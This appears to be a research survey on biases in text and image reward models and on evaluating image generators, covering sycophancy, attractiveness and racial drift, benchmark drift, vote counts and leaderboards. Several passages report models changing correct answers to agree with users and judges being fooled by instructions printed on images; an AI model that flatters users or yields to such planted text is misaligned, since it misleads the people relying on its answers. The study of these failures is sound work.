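The reward models got all of these questions right without a suggestion, so the last column should be 100% throughout. Since it falls short, adding any suggestion seems to disturb the scores, and some of the errors in the middle column may have little to do with agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of sycophancy because it almost always followed a correct suggestion but also followed a wrong one more than half the time.

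Preference data give only weak evidence that raters teach reward models to favor replies that validate the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far replies in three datasets validated the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. *PARROT* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of similar size by Sharma and colleagues, that matching a user's beliefs makes a reply about 6% more likely to be preferred.

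Raters in general only slightly prefer sycophancy, but some preference data could still teach it. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

Automated judges can add to the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the more flattering of two replies about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges were instructed to play those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers picked those values because they were likely to produce it.

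Reward models can also favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a reply was under that model than under the others, and compared this with the reply's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. Squaring these larger correlations suggests that style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings for those pairs. A developer who tunes a generator with a reward model that favours the generator's style may mistake high rewards for that style as a sign of quality.

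### Attractive faces

The best-documented spurious feature for images is facial attractiveness. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces its influence from human judgements to reward models and then to generated images.

The analysis covered 47 participants, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that AI had made all the images, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants were told to rank the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

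The main test used only the real photographs, which should all rank equally on fidelity, but participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so under both the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006). The bias was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), so careful instructions seem to reduce it but not remove it. The p-values are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't measure its size.

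One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so putting a face first may have led them to rate it more highly. They also tended to give higher trustworthiness ratings to faces they had ranked higher, which could have the same explanation.

Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard. Public leaderboards often use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. One team consisted of the less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness 34.1) and the other of the more attractive generated faces (67.9). Both started at 1,500 points. Over 10,000 simulations using the participants' choices, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons.

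Reversing the selection gave the real photographs a lead of only about 12 points, or 52% of wins. A smaller lead was to be expected, because the attractiveness gap was 10 points in this simulation and 34 in the first. But under the fidelity wording, the generated faces stayed about 3 points ahead even when they were less attractive, so something other than attractiveness may also have helped them. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as a measurement of how inaccurate any real leaderboard is.

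Researchers took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "attractive", "young" or "wearing lipstick". They scored the resulting 16,000 images with five reward models, including MPS, which learned from human comparisons.

| Reward model | Correlation between "attractive" and score | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
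| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Plain CLIP did not have this pattern. Its strongest correlation was with heavy makeup, at −0.33. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so their preference for attractive faces probably came from the human choices they learned from. The weaker effect in ImageReward fits this explanation, because its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt over personal taste. But ImageReward also started from BLIP instead of CLIP, which could account for some of the difference.

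The editing model may have made unintended changes, such as smoothing the skin or improving the lighting in an edit for attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models trained on real images as well as generated ones. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in two datasets. This is weaker than the 0.52 for edited images, but editing faults can't explain it.

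Optimising for these scores can override the prompt. ReNO raises an image's score by adjusting the generator's starting noise, much as Bai and colleagues did with personal rewards. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the image generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, producing faces that averaged 0.15 on a predicted attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average rose to 0.87. In a similar test on 300 images with three different face prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, according to a classifier.

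### Sexualised images and drift towards White subjects

ReNO is also the basis of an audit by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*. At each step, it updates the starting noise as follows:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × r(image, prompt)]

The gradient is the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest, and η sets the step size. K is a regularisation term that constrains the noise, and λ sets the weight of the reward r. With a negative λ, the steps lower the reward instead of raising it. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 such steps with three generators and several reward models.

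The first experiment used prompts that named a gender and sometimes an ethnicity and an everyday activity, such as riding a bike. None of the prompts asked for sexual content or exposed skin. An automatic classifier flagged images that were sexual or otherwise unsafe for work, before and after optimisation. Optimising with PickScore raised the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for female subjects as for male subjects.

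The cause may be the prompts in PickScore's training data. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) points out that this dataset, Pick-a-Pic, still contains a notable number of sexual prompts despite moderation. Someone who asks for a nude will reasonably choose the picture with more bare skin. If PickScore learned from such choices to reward bare skin regardless of the prompt, the error is in how it generalized rather than in the raters' choices.

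For the second test, Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt mentioning only a doctor. They then ran ReNO with the same prompt. To classify race before and after optimisation, they compared each image with averaged photographs of people who had stated their own race. Optimisation with HPSv2 turned 89.2% of the non-White subjects White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Subjects who started White almost always stayed White.

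The direction of the reward seems to matter, because lowering the reward with a negative λ kept far more of the subjects non-White. Without that result, the drift might be explained by the generators returning to their usual output, since finding the unusual starting noise had taken a long search. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the classifier relied on CLIP, which is also the basis of HPSv2, and each reward model had a different λ. But ImageReward, which doesn't build on CLIP, produced a similar drift.

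When HPSv2 and ImageReward scored sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender, they ranked White subjects highest on average, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the scores tended to favour whichever gender is more common in that job in US employment statistics. The reward models may therefore be rewarding how typical an image looks.

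This could explain two apparently conflicting results on gender. Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 made faces in portraits more female, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects male in pictures of people at work. A reward for looking typical could shift gender in either direction, depending on the prompt, although the two tests also used different reward models.

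Generators can have similar biases. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) examined photo-editing models and found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the results. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, and 44% for White people. The test involved no reward model, although human preferences may have played a part in training the editing models.

### Requests for dark, ugly or sad pictures

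Rewarding beauty is a mistake when someone asks for an unattractive image. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary image captions and had a vision-language model rewrite each one to ask for qualities that most people dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion. They generated an image from each version of the caption, and reward models scored both images against the rewritten one. A large vision-language model judged which image fitted the rewritten caption better, and its judgments agreed well with people's.

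| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting image |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore, built on CLIP | 85.1% |
| ImageReward, built on BLIP | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1, built on CLIP | 56.5% |
| HPSv3, built on a vision-language model | 38.1% |

Every reward model here did worse than plain CLIP and BLIP, so a failure to understand the prompts is not a good explanation. In nearly all pairs, the image from the rewritten prompt was the right answer. HPSv3 therefore usually scored the conventional image higher, even though it did not match the prompt.

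Reward models can also score a happy face above one that matches the prompt. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, and gave the reward models a prompt that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95%.

They also tested 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or grain. For each one, a generator made a clean image of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both images against a prompt that included the effect. The clean images scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

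Guo and colleagues also report that about 10,000 real paintings had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, lower than the averages for most modern image generators. This is weaker evidence because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts, and scores aren't reliably comparable across prompts.

Many raters were asked to judge beauty, so this bias isn't strictly spurious. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, the annotators behind HPSv2 put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt. HPSv2.1 does much the same when the two conflict. HPSv3 learned mainly from pairs on which nearly all annotators agreed. Guo and colleagues argue that this filter removes the unconventional tastes that would have countered the bias. They accept that pleasing most people is a reasonable default but object when it overrides an explicit request.

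Image generators tuned on reward scores can have the same problem. Guo and colleagues tested a version of Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the image it made from the original caption.

### Are visual features harder to measure?

Developers can adjust a reply's score for length by counting its words, but they have no similar count for attractiveness or mood in an image. Changing either one also changes what the image shows. Spurious features may therefore be harder to isolate in images than in text, but the evidence only partly supports this.

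Some visual features are as easy to measure as length. Brightness, for example, is an average of pixel values, and software can change it without moving or removing any object. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made changes like this to 500 images and asked eight vision-language models to score how well each image matched its instruction. They brightened images, adjusted mid-tones, added black borders, applied beauty filters to faces and wrote text on the picture. All eight models gave some altered images higher scores than the originals. Printing the instruction on the image raised scores most reliably.

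Reward models can overrate oversaturated images. *EditReward* (2025) describes an image-editing reward model that gave 3.8 out of 4 to an oversaturated picture that human experts rated at about 2. Brightness and saturation are easy to change, so developers can try to reduce this bias by varying them at random during training, as Ban and colleagues did for their reward model.

Some features of text can't simply be counted. Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases related to length and hedging by removing a single direction from its internal representation. This did not work well for sycophancy, because agreement with the user was mixed with useful information about whether an answer was correct.

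Attractiveness was easier to correct for than this. Mannering and colleagues trained a model to predict it and used the predictions to adjust HPSv3's scores. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. So a feature with no natural unit can still be corrected for if another model can estimate it, but that model's errors and biases then affect the corrected score. The attractiveness predictor agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and those labels reflect the tastes of particular groups.

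A more lasting difference is that some text has a right answer. Fein and colleagues knew which mathematical solution was correct, so they could tell when rewarding padding was a mistake. Mannering and colleagues had to assume that two real portraits were equally good. Images allow a firmer test when the question is narrow enough. Brightening a picture of three flamingos doesn't change the number of flamingos, so it shouldn't raise a score for how well the picture matches its prompt.

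### Does sycophancy have a visual counterpart?

No published study seems to have measured sycophancy in image generators or in the reward models that train them. Research on "visual sycophancy" instead concerns models that write text about images. *PENDULUM* (2025) describes two models that correctly counted three football players in a picture, then changed their answer to two after the user suggested that number. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports that models give in to users more often when they see an image than when they read a description of it.

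*SycoPhantasy* (2026) comes closer to reward models because it studies vision-language models as judges of images. It uses "sycophancy" to mean scoring an image too high and giving reasons that the image doesn't support. But a model can overrate an image in this way even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion.

Part of the difficulty is that an image prompt usually describes something to draw rather than making a claim that could be wrong. If someone asks for a castle on the moon, drawing one is not flattery. The nearest equivalent might be a portrait editor that makes users look more attractive than they are because its reward model favours attractive faces. The tests of attractiveness bias used pictures of other people, so they don't show whether users prefer flattering pictures of themselves or whether reward models learn that preference from them.

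Text reward models can give too much weight to what the user believes, while HPSv3 gives too little weight to what the user asked for when the request is for a dark, blurred or sad image.

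## How can one tell that an image generator has improved?

No single test shows whether an image generator has improved. Software can check part of what a prompt asks for, such as the number of dogs or the wording on a sign. People still have to vote on whether the picture looks good, and detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of votes.

### What software can check

A program can check a mathematical answer or run unit tests on code, but it can't check an essay or a chat reply this way. A painting of a storm is more like a short story than a mathematics problem, so comparing it with mathematics makes images look much harder to evaluate than text. The fair comparison for a mathematics problem is the part of an image request that has a definite answer, such as "three dogs" or the name on a shop front.

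Lettering comes closest to a unit test. In their work on tuning image generators, Ban and colleagues had a vision-language model transcribe all the text in an image without seeing the prompt. They then scored each piece of text that the prompt had asked for:

score = 0.5 × exact + 0.3 × partial + 0.2 × recall

"Exact" is 1 if the requested text appears letter for letter and 0 otherwise. "Partial" measures how similar the two strings are, and "recall" is the share of the requested words that appear anywhere in the image. If the prompt asks for a sign reading "OPEN LATE" and the generator produces "OPEN LATF", exact is 0, partial is about 0.89 because eight of nine characters match, and recall is 0.5. The combined score is 0.37. Unlike a unit test, this check depends on a model that can misread a correct sign. It also ignores whether the words are on the sign or on the wall behind it.

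People agree well on narrow questions like these, so they can judge part of an image almost objectively. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), which tests images against explicit requirements, individual annotators matched the consensus of the others 94.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. That kappa is far above the 0.27 and 0.39 for preferences between text replies, although those two figures are weighted kappas.

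### Why the older metrics failed

For years, the standard score for image generators was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which doesn't look at the prompt at all. It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-classification network, and compares the two sets of internal features:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how the features vary, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the generated images resemble the real ones more closely as a group. Shuffling the generated images among the prompts would make nearly every image wrong for its prompt but leave the FID unchanged. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) adds that a group-level score can't show which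 prompts a generator handles badly.

CLIPScore measures the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, with a smaller angle giving a higher score. It rewards a match in general subject matter but is unreliable for checking whether the image contains the right number of objects.

Xu and colleagues tested both metrics in 2023. They took 100 prompts from real users, generated ten images per prompt with each of six generators, and picked each generator's best image. Annotators then ranked these images, and the researchers ordered the generators by number of wins.

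| Generator | Rank by people | Rank by CLIPScore | Rank by FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

CLIPScore's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.60, and FID's was 0.09. With only six generators, even a correlation of 0.60 could easily arise by chance. The comparison also disadvantages FID, because Xu and colleagues computed it on captions of everyday photographs, while people judged images made from users' own prompts. When the researchers computed their own metric, ImageReward, on those captions, its correlation with human judgments fell from 1.00 to 0.77. The exact figures therefore mean little, but FID ignores the prompt, so it was always unlikely to track what users want.

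### GenEval and its drift from human judgement

*GenEval* (2023) replaced these overall scores with specific checks. Its 553 short prompts ask for things like two objects, a certain number of objects, or one object to the left of another. A detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, finds the objects in the generated image. Software counts them and compares their positions, and CLIP identifies their colours. At its release, GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 percentage points higher than CLIPScore's.

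GenEval agrees less well with human judgement than it used to. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight generators. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, GenEval rated 44.8% of images correct and people rated 42.5% correct. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, the figures were 75.4% and 93.1%. That gap of 17.7 points is much larger than the gains of two or three points on GenEval that papers often present as progress.

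The errors also change the order. GenEval places Gemini below two other recent generators, Qwen-Image (81.4%) and Bagel (78.8%), while people placed it first.

The detector is the main cause. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table in another style, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval counted the image as wrong. Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for this problem, in which the generators change but the detector stays the same. A well-written unit test avoids it by running the code, so correct code passes however unusual it looks.

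GenEval is also close to its ceiling. Many developers have a language model expand a short prompt before generating the image. With expanded prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of images correct for all four recent generators, and 96.7% for Gemini. Most of the remaining differences in GenEval scores therefore probably come from detector errors. *EPIC* (2026) found further signs of such errors when GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. The recheck covered only rejected images, so it can't show how many wrong images GenEval accepts.

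GenEval 2, a replacement for GenEval, has 800 harder prompts. Kamath and colleagues count the "atoms" in each prompt, meaning the objects, attributes, numbers and relations that the image has to get right. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. There are 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten. The best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

That figure is low mostly because the test is strict. If a generator got each atom right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, it would get about 38% of these prompts completely right. But the longest prompts are harder than this calculation suggests. It predicts 20% success at ten atoms, whereas the recent generators averaged close to zero.

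To score images automatically, Kamath and colleagues ask a vision-language model one question per atom and record the probability it gives to the right answer. They combine these probabilities in two ways. The ordinary average estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities, so one clear failure lowers it sharply. For example, four probabilities of 0.95 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.77 but a geometric mean of 0.53.

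The geometric mean of the scores on separate questions was higher for a correct image than for an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a method that asks one question about the whole prompt. The one-question method became less accurate on generators newer than the model doing the judging. Asking separate questions reduced this drift, but Kamath and colleagues expect it could still appear over a longer period.

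Some researchers now avoid relying on a single judge model, whose errors could distort the results. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval 2 results from both the official judge and a second, unrelated model that answers the same questions.

### One prompt as a checklist

GenEval's prompts follow templates, so the checks could be written in advance. For free-form prompts, a language model has to write the questions for each prompt. *TIFA* (2023) did this early on, with 25,000 questions for about 4,000 prompts. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) added links between questions, so that a question about an object's colour depends on whether the object is there.

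Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, use the same idea and give the example of a red cat sitting on a blue chair. Suppose a generator responds with a blue chair that has a red cushion on it and no cat:

| Check | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | – | No |
| The cat is red | Cat | No, without asking |
| There is a chair | – | Yes |
| The chair is blue | Chair | Yes |
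| The cat sits on the chair | Cat and chair | No, without asking |

The score is the share of checks that pass, here two out of five, or 40%. Without the links, the judge might answer yes to the question about the cat's colour because of the red cushion, which would raise the score to 60%.

Suppose the picture does have a red cat on a blue chair, but the cat has five legs, its tail merges with the armrest, and the shadows fall in two directions. It still passes all five checks and scores 100%. A photograph, a cartoon and an oil painting of the scene would also score 100%, because the prompt doesn't specify a style.

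Ban and colleagues wrote a separate list of questions for what these checks leave out. For the same prompt, it covers the cat's anatomy and fur, the chair's perspective, the lighting, the colours, the composition, and whether the cat and chair meet naturally. Some of these questions have fairly clear answers, since most people can spot a fifth leg. But whether a composition is well balanced is a matter of opinion, even if the judge has to answer yes or no.

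A checklist derived from the prompt also misses unrequested things in the image. In their later work on tuning, Ban and colleagues found a generator that painted garbled writing on a napkin, though the prompt hadn't asked for any text. They added a question about whether the image is free of prominent extras, but used it only for some prompts, because someone who asks for a spaceship "with no background" wants nothing else in the picture, while someone who types "cat in red moccasins" leaves the rest to the generator. Classifying the prompts also takes judgement. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict, open or in between, and agreed with the automatic classifier on 77.8% of them.

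Even for the checkable part, a generator's score depends on the prompts and questions used. Arena-T2I Hard contains 310 long prompts from real users, with about 30 questions each. Eleven leading generators scored between 52.3% and 85.5% on it, while ten of them scored at least 94.7% on DPG-Bench, an older checklist benchmark. When a different language model wrote the questions, every generator's score fell by 5 to 9 points, but none moved more than one place in the ranking, so the ranking is more informative than the percentage.

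### How many votes does a comparison need?

For anatomy, lighting and style, the usual test is to show people images from the old and the new generator and ask which they prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for the number of votes. Suppose people prefer the new generator with probability 0.5 + δ. After n votes, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, δ must be about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives

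n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 52% | 6,575 |

Halving the margin between two generators quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. A test with 100 votes would often miss a real win rate of 60%, so finding no significant difference in such a test is weak evidence that the generators are equally good.

Lee recommends estimating δ from a small pilot, and the 56% example assumes a pilot of 50 votes. A win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of 7 points, so the true rate could easily be 63%, which needs only about 156 votes, or 50%, which would mean there is no difference to detect. A pilot this small is a poor basis for planning a test of a small difference, though it can identify a large one.

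The formula also gives a best case, because it counts only independent votes and leaves out ties, which are common when two models are close. In Chatbot Arena, the typical tie rate was 11.4% over all well-tested pairs of models and 21.1% for pairs with a win rate between 40% and 60%.

Lee calls a win rate in that range a near-tie and reports how common near-ties are for chat, images and code:

| Medium | What each comparison covers | Minimum votes | Near-ties |
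|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Two models, over many prompts | 200 | 6 of 34 (17.6%) |
| Images | Two models, on a single prompt | 10 | 710 of 5,016 (14.2%) |
| Code | Two models, over many prompts | 10 | 27 of 66 (41%) |

These shares can't be used to rank the media by difficulty, because the comparisons differ. The image data come from Pick-a-Pic, where each comparison covers one prompt. One generator may win nearly every vote against another on a prompt for a red cat and lose nearly every vote on a prompt for a castle. Neither comparison is a near-tie, even if the generators are equally good overall.

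The minimum of ten votes adds noise, because even if people have no preference, ten votes will produce a win rate outside the near-tie range about a third of the time. Votes on one Pick-a-Pic prompt may also come from the same user, which makes them less independent. And 34 pairs of chat models are too few for a precise estimate, since 6 out of 34 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 34%. The data do support Lee's more modest conclusion that all three media have many comparisons that would take hundreds or thousands of votes to settle.

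One overall vote also mixes several kinds of improvement. *Alchemist* (2025) had trained assessors compare images separately on match with the prompt, aesthetic quality, amount of detail, and visible defects. Three assessors judged each pair, and the researchers tested each criterion on its own. Separate results can show that a generator makes prettier pictures but follows prompts less closely, which a single win rate might hide. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed earlier human evaluations in the research literature and found problems with their reliability and with how openly researchers described them.

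### What a public leaderboard measures

Public leaderboards can collect far more votes than most research teams. On Arena's, visitors enter a prompt, see images from two generators without knowing which made which, and pick one. The site converts these votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In September 2026, a version of the generator FLUX.2-dev that Ban and colleagues had tuned scored 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original. That 69-point lead implies a win rate of about 60% and is well outside the margins of 13 and 14 points on the two scores. Nano-banana-2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro were much closer, at 1,261 ± 5 and 1,258 ± 4. A three-point lead implies a win rate of 50.4% and would take about 140,000 direct votes to confirm by Lee's formula, so a higher place on the list doesn't necessarily mean a better generator.

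The score measures which images Arena's visitors prefer, on average, for the prompts they happen to enter. This is valuable evidence because the voters are real users with their own prompts. But the score doesn't show why an image won, and the portrait simulation suggested that more attractive faces can raise it without any gain in fidelity.

The Arena leaderboard is also an imperfect guide to how well generators follow prompts. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the eleven generators on the Arena-T2I Hard checklist, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but tenth on the checklist. Ban and colleagues conclude that a high leaderboard position does not predict how faithfully a generator follows prompts, and suggest that voters sometimes put beauty ahead of faithfulness.

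This goes too far. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.64 for these eleven generators, so a generator's place on the leaderboard is some evidence of its faithfulness. The prompts in Arena-T2I Hard are also about four times as long as a typical prompt sampled from Arena, and a generator may follow short prompts well but long ones poorly. This difference in length could explain part of the mismatch, even if voters care a great deal about getting what they asked for.

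Votes on single images can't measure variety either. A generator that produces nearly the same castle for every request for a castle could do well on a leaderboard but would be little help to someone looking for ideas. Arabzadeh and colleagues studied people's choices between grids of images and found that automatic scores matched those choices better when the scores took variety into account.

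## Does skill at judging text carry over to judging images?

Models that judge text about images well usually judge generated images well too. But this seems to be because stronger models do better at both, and there is little evidence that training a judge on text improves its judgement of images.

Research on "multimodal" reward models often uses that term for both judging text about an image and judging generated images. In the first task, a model might look at a photograph of a kitchen and pick the better of two written descriptions. In the second, it might read a prompt asking for a kitchen and pick the better of two pictures. Both tasks need vision, but a bad description usually contains a false statement that the model can check against the photograph, while a bad picture may be wrong in a way the prompt never mentions, such as a tap with no sink under it.

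### A benchmark for both tasks

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, tested judges on 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks:

- Text-to-image: two images generated from the same prompt
- Image editing: two edits of one to three input images, made from the same instruction
- Interleaved generation: two outputs that mix text and images, such as illustrated how-to guides
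- Multimodal reasoning: two answers to a question about images, written in text and sometimes accompanied by sketches

For the first three tasks, nine vision-language models judged every candidate pair twice, once in each order. Hu and colleagues discarded pairs on which at least 90% of these verdicts agreed, because easy pairs do little to distinguish better judges from worse ones. Three professional annotators then compared the remaining pairs. They rated how faithful each output was to the instruction, how good it looked and whether any lettering was correct, then gave an overall preference. The researchers dropped pairs with widely differing ratings, an average rating close to the midpoint or a tied vote, which removed about half.

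The reasoning questions have known answers, so those labels depend less on taste. The preferred reply had to give the right answer with reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The rejected reply gave a wrong answer, or reached the right one through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

These are the accuracies of some general vision-language models when asked to pick the better output, with 50% as chance:

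| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% |

Hu and colleagues put human accuracy above 90%. This figure appears to be the annotators' agreement with each other on the pairs left after filtering, which was 95.6% for the three generation tasks. Filtering out contested pairs raised the figure, as it did with HPSv3's data, so the gap between people and judges is probably smaller than it looks.

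In 350 of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, both answers are pure text. Ranking the 15 general judges by accuracy on those pairs gives almost the same order as ranking them on text-to-image pairs, with a rank correlation of about 0.98. But the judges range from small open models to the largest commercial ones, and the large ones tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching a model to judge text would help it judge images.

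### General judges against specialised scorers

On the same text-to-image pairs, the older specialised scorers did little better than chance. ImageReward scored 54.0% and HPSv2 54.7%, against 51.0% for plain CLIPScore. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) sets such results beside accuracy on HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3:

| Scorer or judge | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
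| PickScore | 65.6% | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% |

HPSv3 matches the best general judge on its own kind of data but loses almost 17 points on the other benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro loses only 1.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that many specialised scorers were trained on images from older generators and are worse at judging images from newer ones. The annotators' instructions may also matter. People who have just rated how well an image follows the prompt may give that more weight in their overall choice, whereas HPSv3 often favours a conventionally attractive image over one that follows the prompt.

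The nine-judge filter is unlikely to explain the general judges' lead. The filter used GPT-5 but none of the specialised scorers, so it removed many pairs that GPT-5 would have judged correctly.

The general judges are also much larger than the specialised ones, so their lead doesn't show that specialised training is useless. UnifiedReward started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and training on preferences raised its text-to-image accuracy from 50.4% to 59.8%. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from the same model and raised its accuracy on ImageReward's test set from 55.4% to 67.4%, slightly above ImageReward's own accuracy.

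A specialised judge built on a stronger starting model can catch up with Gemini 3 Pro. *MJ1* (2026) describes a judge that averages 77.0% over the four tasks of Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its starting model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, averaged 58.5% in Hu and colleagues' tests.

Even the best of these figures overstates how accurate a judge would be when training an image generator, where it has to compare outputs of a single model. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro was right 79.7% of the time when the images came from different generators and 70.4% when they came from the same one.

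### Why text benchmarks don't settle it

How much easier text looks to judge than images depends on the text benchmark. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging three reward models gave a score of 88.3% on RewardBench, a widely used text benchmark, which is 14 points above Gemini 3 Pro's text-to-image score. The same three models reached only 77.1% on RM-Bench, another text benchmark, which includes pairs where the worse answer has the more appealing style.

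*RewardEval*, also titled *RewardBench 2*, introduces a harder, text-only successor to RewardBench and reports that models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Taking 20 points from 88.3% would leave about 68%, below Gemini 3 Pro's score on images. This doesn't show that images are easier to judge, because the difference depends mostly on how many easy pairs the makers of each benchmark left in.

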